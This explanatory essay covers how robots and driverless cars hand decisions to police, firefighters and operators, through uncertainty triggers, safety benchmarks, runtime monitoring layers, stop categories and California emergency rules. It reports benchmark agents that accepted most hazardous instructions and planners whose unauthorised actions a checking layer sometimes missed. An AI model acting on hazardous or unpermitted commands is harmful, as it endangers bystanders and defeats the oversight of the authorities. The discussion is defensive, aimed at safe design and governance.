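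Suppose the 341st score is 0.8. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that the model gives a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay on the shortlist and the robot asks which one the person meant. If they get 0.9 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st-lowest old score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. Whenever that happens, the right option is on the shortlist. In general, the shortlist contains the right option with probability at least 1 − ε.

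This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and an unlucky set could give worse results. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate a little more strictly, so that the set they drew meets the target with 99% probability. For jobs with several steps, they treat the whole sequence as one example and score it by its worst step, because the robot's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later.

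In one test, a real robot arm had to sort toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. With KnowNo, it completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method with a similar success rate asked for help in every trial.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee covers the choice of a plan, not its execution. In an office kitchen where the target was 85%, KnowNo chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. According to Ren and colleagues, a guarantee of completed tasks assumes that the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can execute the plan, and that the person answers truthfully and correctly. Any of these assumptions could fail at a street cordon, especially the first, because the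 robot may not have noticed the tape.

The guarantee also fails when conditions change. An operator might calibrate a pavement robot on 400 encounters in dry weather, and then it snows. The model now makes more mistakes, but the threshold stays at 0.8. If 30% of the scores in snow are above 0.8, the shortlist will lack the right option 30% of the time instead of 15%. The method does not detect this change. The operator has to notice it, collect new examples and calibrate again, which may take longer than the snow lasts.

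Even if conditions stay the same, a robot with a low error rate can fail often in rare situations, because the rate is an average over all situations. If one encounter in a hundred involves a police cordon, a robot could get every cordon wrong and still be right 99% of the time. An operator could calibrate the robot separately on cordons, but that requires several hundred labelled examples.

Most importantly for handoffs, KnowNo detects uncertainty about what to do next but doesn't check who is entitled to decide. The customer's request to the robot in Mill Street is clear, so the robot's shortlist would contain only one option, to deliver the dinner, and it would drive on. The method is more useful for a narrower question, such as whether a closure is in force. If both "closed" and "open" remain on the shortlist, the robot can treat the street as closed until somebody has checked.

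### How well models recognise danger

Before a machine can refuse or hand over a dangerous action, its software has to recognise the danger. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether AI models can do this. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which is based on injury reports from American hospitals and on limits like those in industrial robot standards. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from a grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to identify the likely injury, assess its severity, and predict what would happen if the robot told the grandmother.

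Five people labelled each written scenario and video, and the researchers discarded those that the five disagreed on too much. In another set of tasks, the model was given a picture and a physical limit of the robot, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kg, and had to point only at objects within that limit.

| What the model had to do | Test material | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
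| Name the likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct, average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Say whether the risk is severe | The same scenarios | 88.7% correct, average of the same models |
| Judge whether an action is safe | The same scenarios | 74% correct, best model |
| Judge the severity of the risk after the action | The same scenarios | 66% correct, best model |
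| Find the last moment to prevent the injury | 287 videos of 5 to 10 seconds | Within half a second in 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only at permitted objects | 164 pictures, each with a stated limit | Limit broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models were better at describing a danger than at judging how an action would affect it, and the second ability matters more for a robot. They also did worse with video than with text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to step in was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for a robot moving at walking pace to travel about a metre.

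Model size also mattered. GPT-5 mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5 at naming the risk, but small models are the ones that fit inside a robot and answer quickly. All the models did better with more time to reason, and Jindal and colleagues improved the results further by training models to reason about the robot's limits. But a vehicle about to enter a junction may not have time for the extra reasoning.

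These results are more than a year old, and AI models change quickly. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, still cited the high violation rates in September 2026, but all the models it named with them date from 2025. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's tasks and directs the software that moves it. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Hansen and Xu both work at Google, so independent tests would be useful.

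Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that comes closer to testing handoffs. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain. The benchmark tests whether the model asks by itself, whereas KnowNo's questions were triggered from outside the model. The announcement gives no scores.

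### From recognising a danger to refusing it

Other tests measure whether a model acts on the danger it has recognised. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises three of them, all set in simulated households or similar environments. One, SafeAgentBench (2024), has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, and agents rejected only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. In another, AGENTSAFE (2025), even models with strong perception rejected almost none of the 8,100 hazardous instructions.

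IS-Bench, also from 2025, has 161 scenarios with 388 risks and checks whether the agent deals with each risk at the right point in the task. Prompting the agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they finished fewer tasks. These results also come from older models and shouldn't be taken as the state of the art. They suggest that an agent may recognize a risk and still not refuse, so an operator has to test for both.

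*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, stresses that a fixed list of questions can't capture how a single action can immediately change the risks around a real robot. It also notes that resetting a test episode in a simulator doesn't show that a robot could recover physically.

All these benchmarks mainly cover hazards, but an action can be forbidden without being hazardous. A robot that moves slowly through a crime scene may hurt nobody and still destroy a footprint that the police wanted. It could answer every injury question correctly without having learned that it wasn't allowed into the scene. *ARC* makes the similar point about ASIMOV-Agentic that a model's good behaviour in tests doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site. It proposes adding a certification of the whole system and a separate layer for the permissions at each site.

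### Robot constitutions

Developers can tell a model what it may not do by giving it a robot constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that the model applies to proposed actions. A rule might prohibit the robot from entering an area the emergency services have closed. A lawyer or fire officer can read such a rule and suggest changes, which is much harder with computer code.

Engineers can write a constitution by hand or have a model generate one from real-world data and then amend it to add exceptions. On the first ASIMOV benchmark, the best generated constitution led to decisions that matched human preferences 84.3% of the time, better than hand-written constitutions or none. This is good evidence that constitutions help, but roughly one decision in six still didn't match human preferences, which is far too many for a rule about police cordons.

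General rules cover more situations than specific ones but are harder to apply because they leave more to interpretation. "Respect the emergency services" covers a firefighter's raised hand, but the model has to work out what respect requires. A constitution also can't help with a closure the cameras have missed, so it seems better suited to the many situations nobody thought to list than to the reserved decisions the operator already knows about.

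### Checking actions while they happen

For reserved decisions, the operator can put a separate program between the planning model and the motors. The program checks each proposed action against a policy and blocks any that the policy forbids, however confident the planning model is.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a layer of this kind in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. It checks whether the robot may use a given skill, compares the action with the policy, monitors the action while it runs, and can undo it or let a person take over. Its rules are separate from the planning model and can vary with the surroundings, so an action allowed in simulation may need approval around people. In 1,000 simulated trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions; at that rate, a fleet whose planners proposed 100 such actions a day would still carry out about four.

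Versions of rival methods, including one that filtered actions through a constitution, did equally well at blocking actions before they started. But when conditions changed during an action, systems without monitoring always continued unsafely, and systems with the new layer still did so in 22.2% of cases.

Street closures often begin after a machine has set off, so it may need to hand off a decision partway through a trip. If a robot enters Mill Street at 18:02 and firefighters tape off the street at 18:04, a check made at the start will find nothing wrong. The software has to keep checking until the robot has left the street.

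The results come from a simulation the researchers designed, with violations they defined. On a real street, the layer would depend on another component to report that the street is closed. Without that information, even a perfect policy check will approve the wrong action.

Google's approach relies more on the planning model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety before acting and can trigger simpler systems, such as collision avoidance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Layering safeguards this way works only if they fail in different situations. If one model both plans an action and judges whether it is safe, a single misreading of the scene can make both the plan and the safety judgment wrong.

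Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and restarts it automatically once the area is clear. This is sensible when a colleague walks past, but if a firefighter stepped in front of the robot to stop it, the robot has to wait until it is released. The software therefore needs to distinguish a stop for safety from a stop on somebody's order. On an earlier version of its safety page, Google DeepMind also cautioned that stopping for people was still under research and was "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

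### Confident error

An uncertainty trigger can't catch a mistake that the model makes with high confidence. If the model gives 99% confidence to "street open", lowering the threshold for sending a question will produce many more questions about other streets before one about this street. The software fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall looks more like this kind of failure than like the January case, in which the car did send a question.

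Asking the same model repeatedly may not help either. As an alternative to KnowNo, Ren and colleagues tried running the language model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counting its answers. In some scenarios, the model never chose the right option, so the method gave that option a probability of zero. It also took 20 times as much computing.

A second source of information that fails for different reasons is more promising. Suppose the robot's camera misses 5% of closures and a city's digital list of closed streets misses 20%, perhaps because staff update it late. If the misses are independent, only 1% of closures will escape both, but they may not be. A street closed for a fire that started three minutes ago is unlikely to be on the list yet, and smoke may be hiding the tape from the camera.

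Each extra source also adds false alarms. If the camera wrongly reports a closure on 2% of open streets and the list does so on 1%, a robot that stops for either will stop needlessly on about 3%. Using both is probably worthwhile for closures, because a needless stop does little harm, but the operator has to pay someone to answer the extra questions.

### Asking too often

A robot that asks about everything will never make an unauthorised decision, but it will get very little done. Test results should therefore include how often the machine asked as well as how often it was right. KnowNo asked for help in 92% of the toy-food trials, which might be tolerable for a person teaching a robot at home but would not be for a police control room with a few hundred robots in its area.

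Too many questions also make the answers worse. People who have approved 50 harmless requests in a row may stop looking closely at the next one, and remote assistants responsible for too many machines will answer late. In the worked example, the authority's error rate was 0.005 and a handoff prevented harm worth 15. If overwork raises that error rate to 0.015, the benefit falls to 5, which equals the loss from a delay valued at 5, so the handoff no longer has a net benefit.

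With KnowNo, calibration lets the operator accept a higher error rate in exchange for fewer questions. Ren and colleagues also tried asking the language model directly whether it was certain, which worked fairly well at some success rates but gave the operator no way to choose the error rate. KnowNo aims to keep its shortlists short on average, which isn't quite the same as asking less often, because a shortlist of two options interrupts a person just as much as one of four. Ren and colleagues suggest that future versions could aim for fewer interruptions instead.

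Operators can cut the number of questions without tolerating more errors by having robots ask about the situation instead of each action. The robot in Mill Street could ask once whether the street is closed and for how long, rather than asking at the tape, at the hose and again at the door of the building. The operator can then pass the answer to every other robot heading that way. The shared answer needs an expiry time, after which any robot that still has to use the street must ask again.

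## What should the machine do until someone decides?

A machine that has asked for a decision still has to do something until the answer arrives. Usually it stops, which is fine for a delivery robot on a wide pavement. But a machine that stops may block a fire engine, fall over or drop what it is holding, and most aircraft can't stop in the air.

### Stopping in the wrong place

Mission Local (2023) published 55 San Francisco Fire Department reports of driverless cars getting in the way of crews. On 5 June 2023, a Waymo car blocked an engine inside its station on Powell Street during an urgent call and took more than two minutes to move. Two days later, a driverless car blocked the same engine for more than eight minutes, until a remote Waymo employee had it switched to manual mode. In July, a Cruise driverless car stopped where a crew needed to put up its ladder outside a burning block of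 flats with people inside.

Those cases are three years old, but the problem continues. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA told developers that driverless cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters.

Other drivers also have to notice a stationary car in a live lane in time to avoid it, which is hard on a motorway at night. A single cause can stop many cars at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets and the company had to suspend its service temporarily, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

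### The minimal risk condition

EU law defines a vehicle's minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The vehicle reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder. Kröger and Brettin (2026) point out in *Automated vehicles* that this condition is only the least risky state available in the situation, so it isn't necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Drafts for the new UN regulation, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition".

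How good a stopping place is depends on how long the car will be there. Let M be the risk of getting to the place, s the risk per minute of standing in it, and T the wait in minutes. The total risk is

M + sT

Suppose a car with a faulty sensor can either stop in its lane, where M is 0 and s is 3, or drive 300 metres to a lay-by, where M is 5 and s is 0.2. These values of M and s are invented. Stopping in the lane is safer only if help arrives within about 1.8 minutes. If help takes eight minutes, as it did on Powell Street, stopping in the lane carries 24 units of risk and going to the lay-by carries 6.6. An operator that assumes its staff will answer quickly will therefore choose worse stopping places when those staff are overloaded.

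Regulators have written much more about how a car should reach this state than about how it should leave it. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including flash ice, a lost radio connection and violent passengers, and the right way out can differ for each. Under EU law, the vehicle may leave only after its own checks, a human operator, or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. In Germany, a remote supervisor checks the manoeuvre the car proposes and can suggest another if the car requests one. Under Swiss rules, only a driver on the spot may move a car that can't move itself. A 2024 ISO standard always requires some human interaction before the car resumes.

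Kröger and Brettin doubt that passing the problem to a remote person solves it. They expect errors because that person may have been idle for an hour and must suddenly understand a stranded car's situation from incomplete data, perhaps while supporting several other cars.

All these conditions for leaving concern the fault or obstacle that made the car stop, not whether the police still need it to stay.

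Regulators may also never learn that a car stopped in a poor place. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering society SAE noted in April 2026 that the draft UN regulation required no report when a car reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe location. The draft didn't define an unsafe location either.

### Stop categories for machinery

Makers of industrial machinery have a more exact vocabulary. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

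- Category 0: the machine cuts power to its motors at once. Brakes, friction and gravity determine what happens next.
- Category 1: the motors bring the machine to rest under control, and then the machine cuts their power.
- Category 2: the motors bring the machine to rest under control and keep their power while it stands still.

A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the control software, so it works even when the software is faulty, but a fast-moving arm may coast along an unplanned path before its brakes hold it. A category 1 stop avoids this if the controller keeps working for another second or so. A category 2 stop lets the machine hold its position and resume quickly, but the motors stay powered, so a fault could start them moving again. An emergency-stop button must therefore trigger category 0 or 1. Separate workplace rules govern the decision to restart.

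These categories work well for a machine bolted to the floor. A two-legged robot uses its motors to balance, so a category 0 stop makes it collapse. The top of a toppling rigid pole 1.7 metres tall hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A robot with limp joints would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it might weigh 60 kilograms and land on a child. A category 1 stop is safer if the robot sits or kneels before its power is cut, which takes a few seconds and some clear floor. With a category 2 stop, it can stay on its feet, but only while its battery lasts and its balance software works. ISO has been drafting a separate standard, 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

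Engineers can build a robot gripper that stays closed without power, so that a power cut doesn't drop a crate on somebody's foot. But the same gripper will also stay closed on a trapped hand, so safety standards for industrial robots require a way to move the arm without drive power in an emergency.

Suppose a care robot is lifting a patient out of bed when its camera fails. If it lets go, the patient falls, and if its brakes lock, the patient hangs in the air until a nurse comes. The best safe state is probably to have the patient back on the mattress, but the robot would have to keep moving for several seconds without its camera to get there. Its designers have to decide beforehand whether to allow this, because there is no time to consult them during the lift.

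An aircraft has even less choice. A small drone can hover, but hovering uses battery that it needs to get home. If it has six minutes of power left and home is four minutes away, it can wait two minutes for an answer and then must leave or land where it is. Larger remotely piloted aircraft usually follow a preprogrammed route when they lose their radio link, so that air traffic controllers can predict where they will go.

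### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody on board struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The best official account so far is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published in March. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the school. The girl got out of the last car in a queue of five and hurried across the road behind a large SUV stopped in front of that car. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

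Waymo had published its own account in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The two accounts agree on most points, but Waymo is the only source for several details that favour it.

| Point | Waymo | NTSB, preliminary |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before braking | About 17 mph | 17 mph |
| Speed at impact | Under 6 mph | Not given |
| What an attentive human driver would have done | Hit the girl at about 14 mph, according to Waymo's model | Not given |
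| Call to 911 | Waymo called | A Waymo remote assistant in Michigan called |
| Move to the kerb | The car moved after stopping | The same assistant later directed the car there |
| Release | The car stayed until police cleared it to leave | The car stayed until police arrived |

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) contains a copy of the federal crash report, which also gives an impact speed, 6 mph, but Waymo wrote that report too. The NTSB's account isn't fully independent either. According to Santa Monica Lookout's *Details of Waymo Collision with Child Released* (2026), the NTSB used video from the car and a school camera, along with information from the police and Waymo.

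Witnesses called 911, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). This is compatible with the NTSB's finding, since several people often report the same crash. Accounts of the girl's injuries differ. Police said that first responders evaluated her and reported no injuries, while Waymo later told NHTSA that her injuries were minor, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). The NTSB also records minor injuries and no ambulance trip to hospital.

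Only Waymo says that the police released the car. The claim is plausible and no official account contradicts it, but the car's staying until officers arrived doesn't show that it waited for their permission to leave.

The car had no time to hand the decision to brake to a person, because slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.7 seconds under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared. Once the car had stopped, there was time to ask, and the first decision went to a remote assistant, who moved the car before the police came. Moving it cleared a lane during the school run, when a stopped car can hide other children. It also changed the crash scene, although the video preserves much of what the police would have wanted to see.

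The greater danger of moving is that somebody may be under the car. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a collision. In 2025, also in San Francisco, a Waymo car pulled away and killed a cat that had been sitting under it for several seconds, the Los Angeles Times reports. A car that has hit someone should therefore stay where it is until a person or an underbody sensor has confirmed that the space beneath it is clear.

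NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the Waymo car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time (*ODI Resume*, 2026). It will also examine Waymo's response after the impact, which may show who made which decisions.

### Überlingen and the limits of deference

Requiring a machine in doubt to always defer to the human authority can be dangerous. On 1 July 2002, deference to a human authority contributed to the deaths of 71 people above Überlingen, a town in southern Germany.

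A Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a cargo Boeing carrying two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and part of his collision-warning system.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. The two units coordinate by radio to give the crews opposite instructions. This works only if both crews follow them.

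The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued an advisory to climb to the Tupolev's crew and an advisory to descend to the Boeing's. The Boeing's pilots followed theirs. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the advisory to climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. Both aircraft descended until they collided. The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised either crew to do.

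The German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as more important than TCAS. It would therefore be unfair to blame the accident on a crew ignoring an obvious rule. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when the crew of a Japanese airliner followed a mistaken instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb. The airliner narrowly missed another aircraft, and about 100 people on board were hurt in the violent manoeuvre.

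In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if it conflicts with the controller's, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They may depart from the TCAS instruction only if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall or approaching ground take priority over TCAS. The crew tells the controller about the manoeuvre. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over, at which point the controller's authority resumes.

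This gives the automatic system priority on one question, for less than a minute, when it has better information than the controller. It doesn't show that machines should overrule people whenever they calculate that their choice is better. In 2018 and 2019, the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were right to fight software that repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The two crashes killed 346 people.

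Governments also kept control when they set the order of precedence through ICAO, and they chose it without the pressure of two aircraft closing on each other. A driverless car's rulebook works similarly when it ranks people's safety above an officer's order.

### Rockets that destroy themselves

Launch safety officials have taken this approach further. They have long had the power to destroy a rocket that strays towards people. Traditionally, an official watched the tracking data and, if necessary, sent a radio command that set off explosive charges on board.

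What matters to that official is where the rocket would land if its engines stopped now. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the distance ahead is

x = v(w + √(w² + 2gh))/g

where v is the horizontal speed, w the vertical speed, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket 50 km up that is climbing at 1,000 metres per second and moving sideways at 1,500 would land about 368 km ahead. Suppose an official needs five seconds to notice a fault, decide and press the button. If the rocket keeps climbing at the same rate while its sideways speed grows by 20 metres per second every second, the landing point moves about 38 km in that time. The official may have approved of destroying the rocket in exactly this situation and still be too late.

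With autonomous flight termination, a computer on the rocket gives the command to destroy it. Before the launch, safety officials review and approve the criteria for destruction, such as a predicted landing point that crosses a line protecting a populated area. The computer checks the rocket's position and speed against these criteria throughout the flight, and fires the charges if the rocket meets one. The decision is still the officials' because they approved the criteria, even though nobody consults them during the flight. SpaceX first used such a system operationally on its Falcon 9 rocket in February 2017.

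Three months later, a case in New Zealand showed that having a person decide isn't always safer. Officials destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket about four minutes into its flight, although it was on course. A contractor's ground equipment had been set up wrongly and lost the tracking data, and the safety procedure required destruction when that happened. Rocket Lab has since moved to an autonomous system that doesn't depend on the ground link. Bad data from the rocket's own sensors could still cause the same mistake.

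The machine must also be able to carry out a correct decision effectively. In April 2023, on SpaceX's first full Starship test flight, the autonomous system fired its destruct charges as designed, but the tumbling rocket took roughly 40 seconds to break up.

### Deciding before there is anything to decide

A handoff during the event can work only if

n + d + a < T

where n is the time it takes to reach the authority, d the time the authority needs to decide, a the time the machine needs to act, and T the time left before the harm. At the tape in Mill Street, T may be an hour, so the robot should ask. At Überlingen it was 36 seconds from the moment TCAS and the controller disagreed. In Santa Monica it was probably about a second.

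Where the sum is larger than T, the authority has to decide in advance. If it doesn't, the machine will still act, either as the company's engineers programmed it to or in a way they didn't think about. The company will then have made the authority's decision for it, perhaps without either noticing.

A decision made in advance needs more detail than an order given at the roadside, because no one will be there to explain it. For instance, a fire service could approve a rule that any driverless car standing in front of its station must move off as soon as the doors open, without waiting for a remote assistant. The rule would have to specify how the car detects that the doors are open, which way it should go, and what it should do if a person is in its path. It would also have to cover missing data, such as when the car's camera is blocked. The fire service might require a car in that condition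 never to stop there, or to accept a radio signal from the station instead.

Deciding in advance works only for situations that someone has foreseen. One category in Kröger and Brettin's list covers events that designers never considered or dismissed as too improbable. In those events, the machine can only enter a general safe state and call for help, which may come late. A mistake in an approved rule affects every machine that uses it, so the authority needs a quick way to withdraw the rule. It also needs a deadline for reapproving the rule, because fire stations move and streets change direction.

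## What happens when police or firefighters direct a driverless car?

California probably has the most detailed US rules on this question. They come from AB 1777, a 2024 state law, and from regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026. The main emergency duties took effect on 1 July 2026 and apply to companies whose cars run without a human operator on board.

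In an invented example, a digger breaks a gas main in Alder Street, Oakland, at 18:00. A driverless car with a passenger in the back has stopped a few metres from the leak, and the fire engine can't get past it. Several more driverless cars are heading for the street. The fire captain has to get this car out and keep the others away.

### Reaching someone who can move the car

The captain arrives at 18:03 and has two ways to contact the company. The final text of the law, in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), requires the company to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever one of its cars is on a public road. Each car must also carry a two-way voice device so that an official standing beside it can talk to the company's staff. On either channel, a person who knows what the company's cars are doing must answer within 30 seconds.

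By 18:03:30 the captain should therefore be talking to somebody who can immobilise the car, let the crew move it, or send it where the captain wants. But the 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, and the law sets no deadline for moving the car. If the remote staff then struggled to move it, most of a delay like the eight minutes on Powell Street could still remain.

Police or firefighters may be able to move the car themselves. If it has an override system that lets someone at the scene take control, the company must give them access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. The duty doesn't apply to cars without such a system, which may include robotaxis built without a steering wheel. Using the override also takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

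### Two minutes to tell the fleet

At 18:04 a dispatcher sends the company an emergency geofencing message, which directs driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. (A geofence is a boundary on a digital map.) The message can identify the area by street address, junction or coordinates, and the sender can use any common means of communication. Police officers and firefighters may also send these messages. The law does not prescribe a way to check who sent a message, so the company needs its own protection against forgeries.

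The message must also state how long the restriction will last, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The dispatcher chooses one hour.

Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The limit applies only to sending that direction, so the street doesn't have to be clear by then.

| Time | What happens in Alder Street | Position under the two-minute rule |
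|---|---|---|
| 18:04:00 | The company receives the message | The two minutes begin |
| 18:05:30 | Another of its cars turns into the street | No breach |
| 18:06:00 | The company issues the direction to its fleet | On time |
| 18:08:24 | That car reaches the far end of the street and leaves | No deadline applies |
| 19:04:00 | The hour runs out | Cars may return unless an official has extended it |

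A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 1.3 kilometres in two minutes. The second car was a kilometre away when the message arrived, so it could reach the leak before the company's deadline passed. After the direction, it needed another 2.4 minutes to cover 400 metres in traffic moving at 10 km/h.

The DMV first proposed a broader rule. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* records complaints that the draft definition of an "avoidance area" went beyond the statute. The department agreed and rewrote the definition around the duty to issue a direction. But its public announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), seems to describe a stricter rule, under which any car inside the zone must leave, no other may enter, and a violation can put the company's permit at risk. A fire captain who has read only the announcement may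 expect the street to be clear of driverless cars at 18:06.

The critics of the draft had a point, because a company can control when it sends a direction but not whether a hose or a line of traffic blocks the car's way out. However, the law already requires companies to monitor the status of every car continuously. Although it doesn't require them to tell the captain which cars are still in the zone and why, they could do so at little extra cost.

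The expiry time is another weak point. If engineers are still repairing the main at 19:04 and nobody has remembered to extend the zone, the fleet may come back. A good handoff route avoids this kind of restart on a timer. A zone that lasts too long does much less harm, because it sends cars around a street that has already reopened. Officials therefore have reason to choose the longer end of a reasonable estimate.

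None of this works unless the dispatcher knows where to send the message. An agency that wants to use the system notifies the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. To have this information in time, Oakland's dispatchers would have needed to notify every driverless-car company in the city several weeks before the digger hit the pipe.

### Instructions written beforehand

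Firefighters also need to know how to approach a particular company's car before they meet one in an emergency. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each company to publish a First Responder Interaction Plan. The plan gives the emergency telephone number and explains how to tell whether the car is driving itself, how to cut its electrical power and how to get it off the road. It also explains how to find out whether anyone is inside and where rescuers can safely cut the bodywork. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same requirements to commercial services.

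Companies must review their plans at least once a year and update them in response to incidents involving police or fire crews. If a review finds nothing wrong, the company can leave the plan unchanged. If it makes a material change to how crews interact with its cars, it must submit a revised plan before running cars under the new arrangements.

A fire department could still have four plans, four telephone numbers and four override procedures. The regulations standardise what each plan must contain, but crews would probably benefit more from a common procedure, such as a single way to disable every car. Pilots have a similar common rule for whether to follow TCAS or a controller when the two conflict.

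The statute exempts driverless lorries from the requirements for a voice device and override access, but their operators must still provide the emergency telephone line. Highway patrol officers also inspect lorries, so an operator must explain how its vehicle will recognise and follow an inspector's directions.

Before AB 1777 took effect, California police had no driver to ticket when they saw a driverless car break a traffic rule. Officers can now send the company a notice of noncompliance. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, according to the Office of Assemblymember Ting (2024), who wrote the law. The notice itself carries no fine, but the regulator can use it as evidence when reviewing the company's permit.

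### The federal complaint of July 2026

A week after the California duties began, NHTSA sent its letter to driverless-car developers across the country. The agency had documented cars that blocked ambulances and fire crews, drove straight into active emergency scenes, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones.

California's telephone line and voice device are of limited use in these cases. If a car doesn't recognise smoke and cones, nothing triggers it to stop or request help, so the first person to report the problem is a firefighter who is also dealing with the fire. A geofencing message helps more because it can stop a car that would have misread the scene, but someone must first have time to send it.

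The letter calls such failures a "functional insufficiency", the vehicle safety engineering term for a system that falls short of what the situation requires even though no part of it has broken. NHTSA also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Developers can reasonably defer work on very rare events, but a fire engine with its lights on is an ordinary sight in any large city.

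The letter supports the claim that driverless cars repeatedly obstruct emergency crews, but it names no company or city and gives no number of incidents. Readers therefore can't use it to calculate how often this happens, compare driverless cars with human drivers, or tell whether the rate is rising or the fleets are just larger. Human drivers also block fire engines, and NHTSA notes that they risk fines and even jail when they do.

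Individual cases, such as the San Francisco obstructions of 2023, show the consequences more clearly. In March 2026, according to press reports, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting downtown until a police officer got in and moved it. Moving the car took the officer away from the response to the shooting.

NHTSA promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions. It didn't ask them to publish written plans, so a fire chief can't easily check whether a company has promised anything specific. Waymo had already announced changes after its cars stalled in San Francisco the previous winter, and those changes are easier to assess because the cause of the stalls is better understood.

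### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire left about 130,000 customers in San Francisco without power, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo cars blocked junctions that day. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* mentions this among the problems that came before the new rules.

In California, drivers must treat a dark traffic signal as an all-way stop. Waymo says its software applied this rule and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm what they had detected, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed. Some of the cars blocked other traffic while they waited.

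This was mainly a failure of capacity. To see roughly how it can happen, suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 40 assistants who each clear two requests a minute, for a total of 80. If each car asks for help every 30 minutes on an ordinary day, the assistants receive about 33 requests a minute and are busy less than half the time.

In a power cut, each car sends a request every five minutes instead. The company then receives 200 requests a minute, and the queue grows by 120 a minute.

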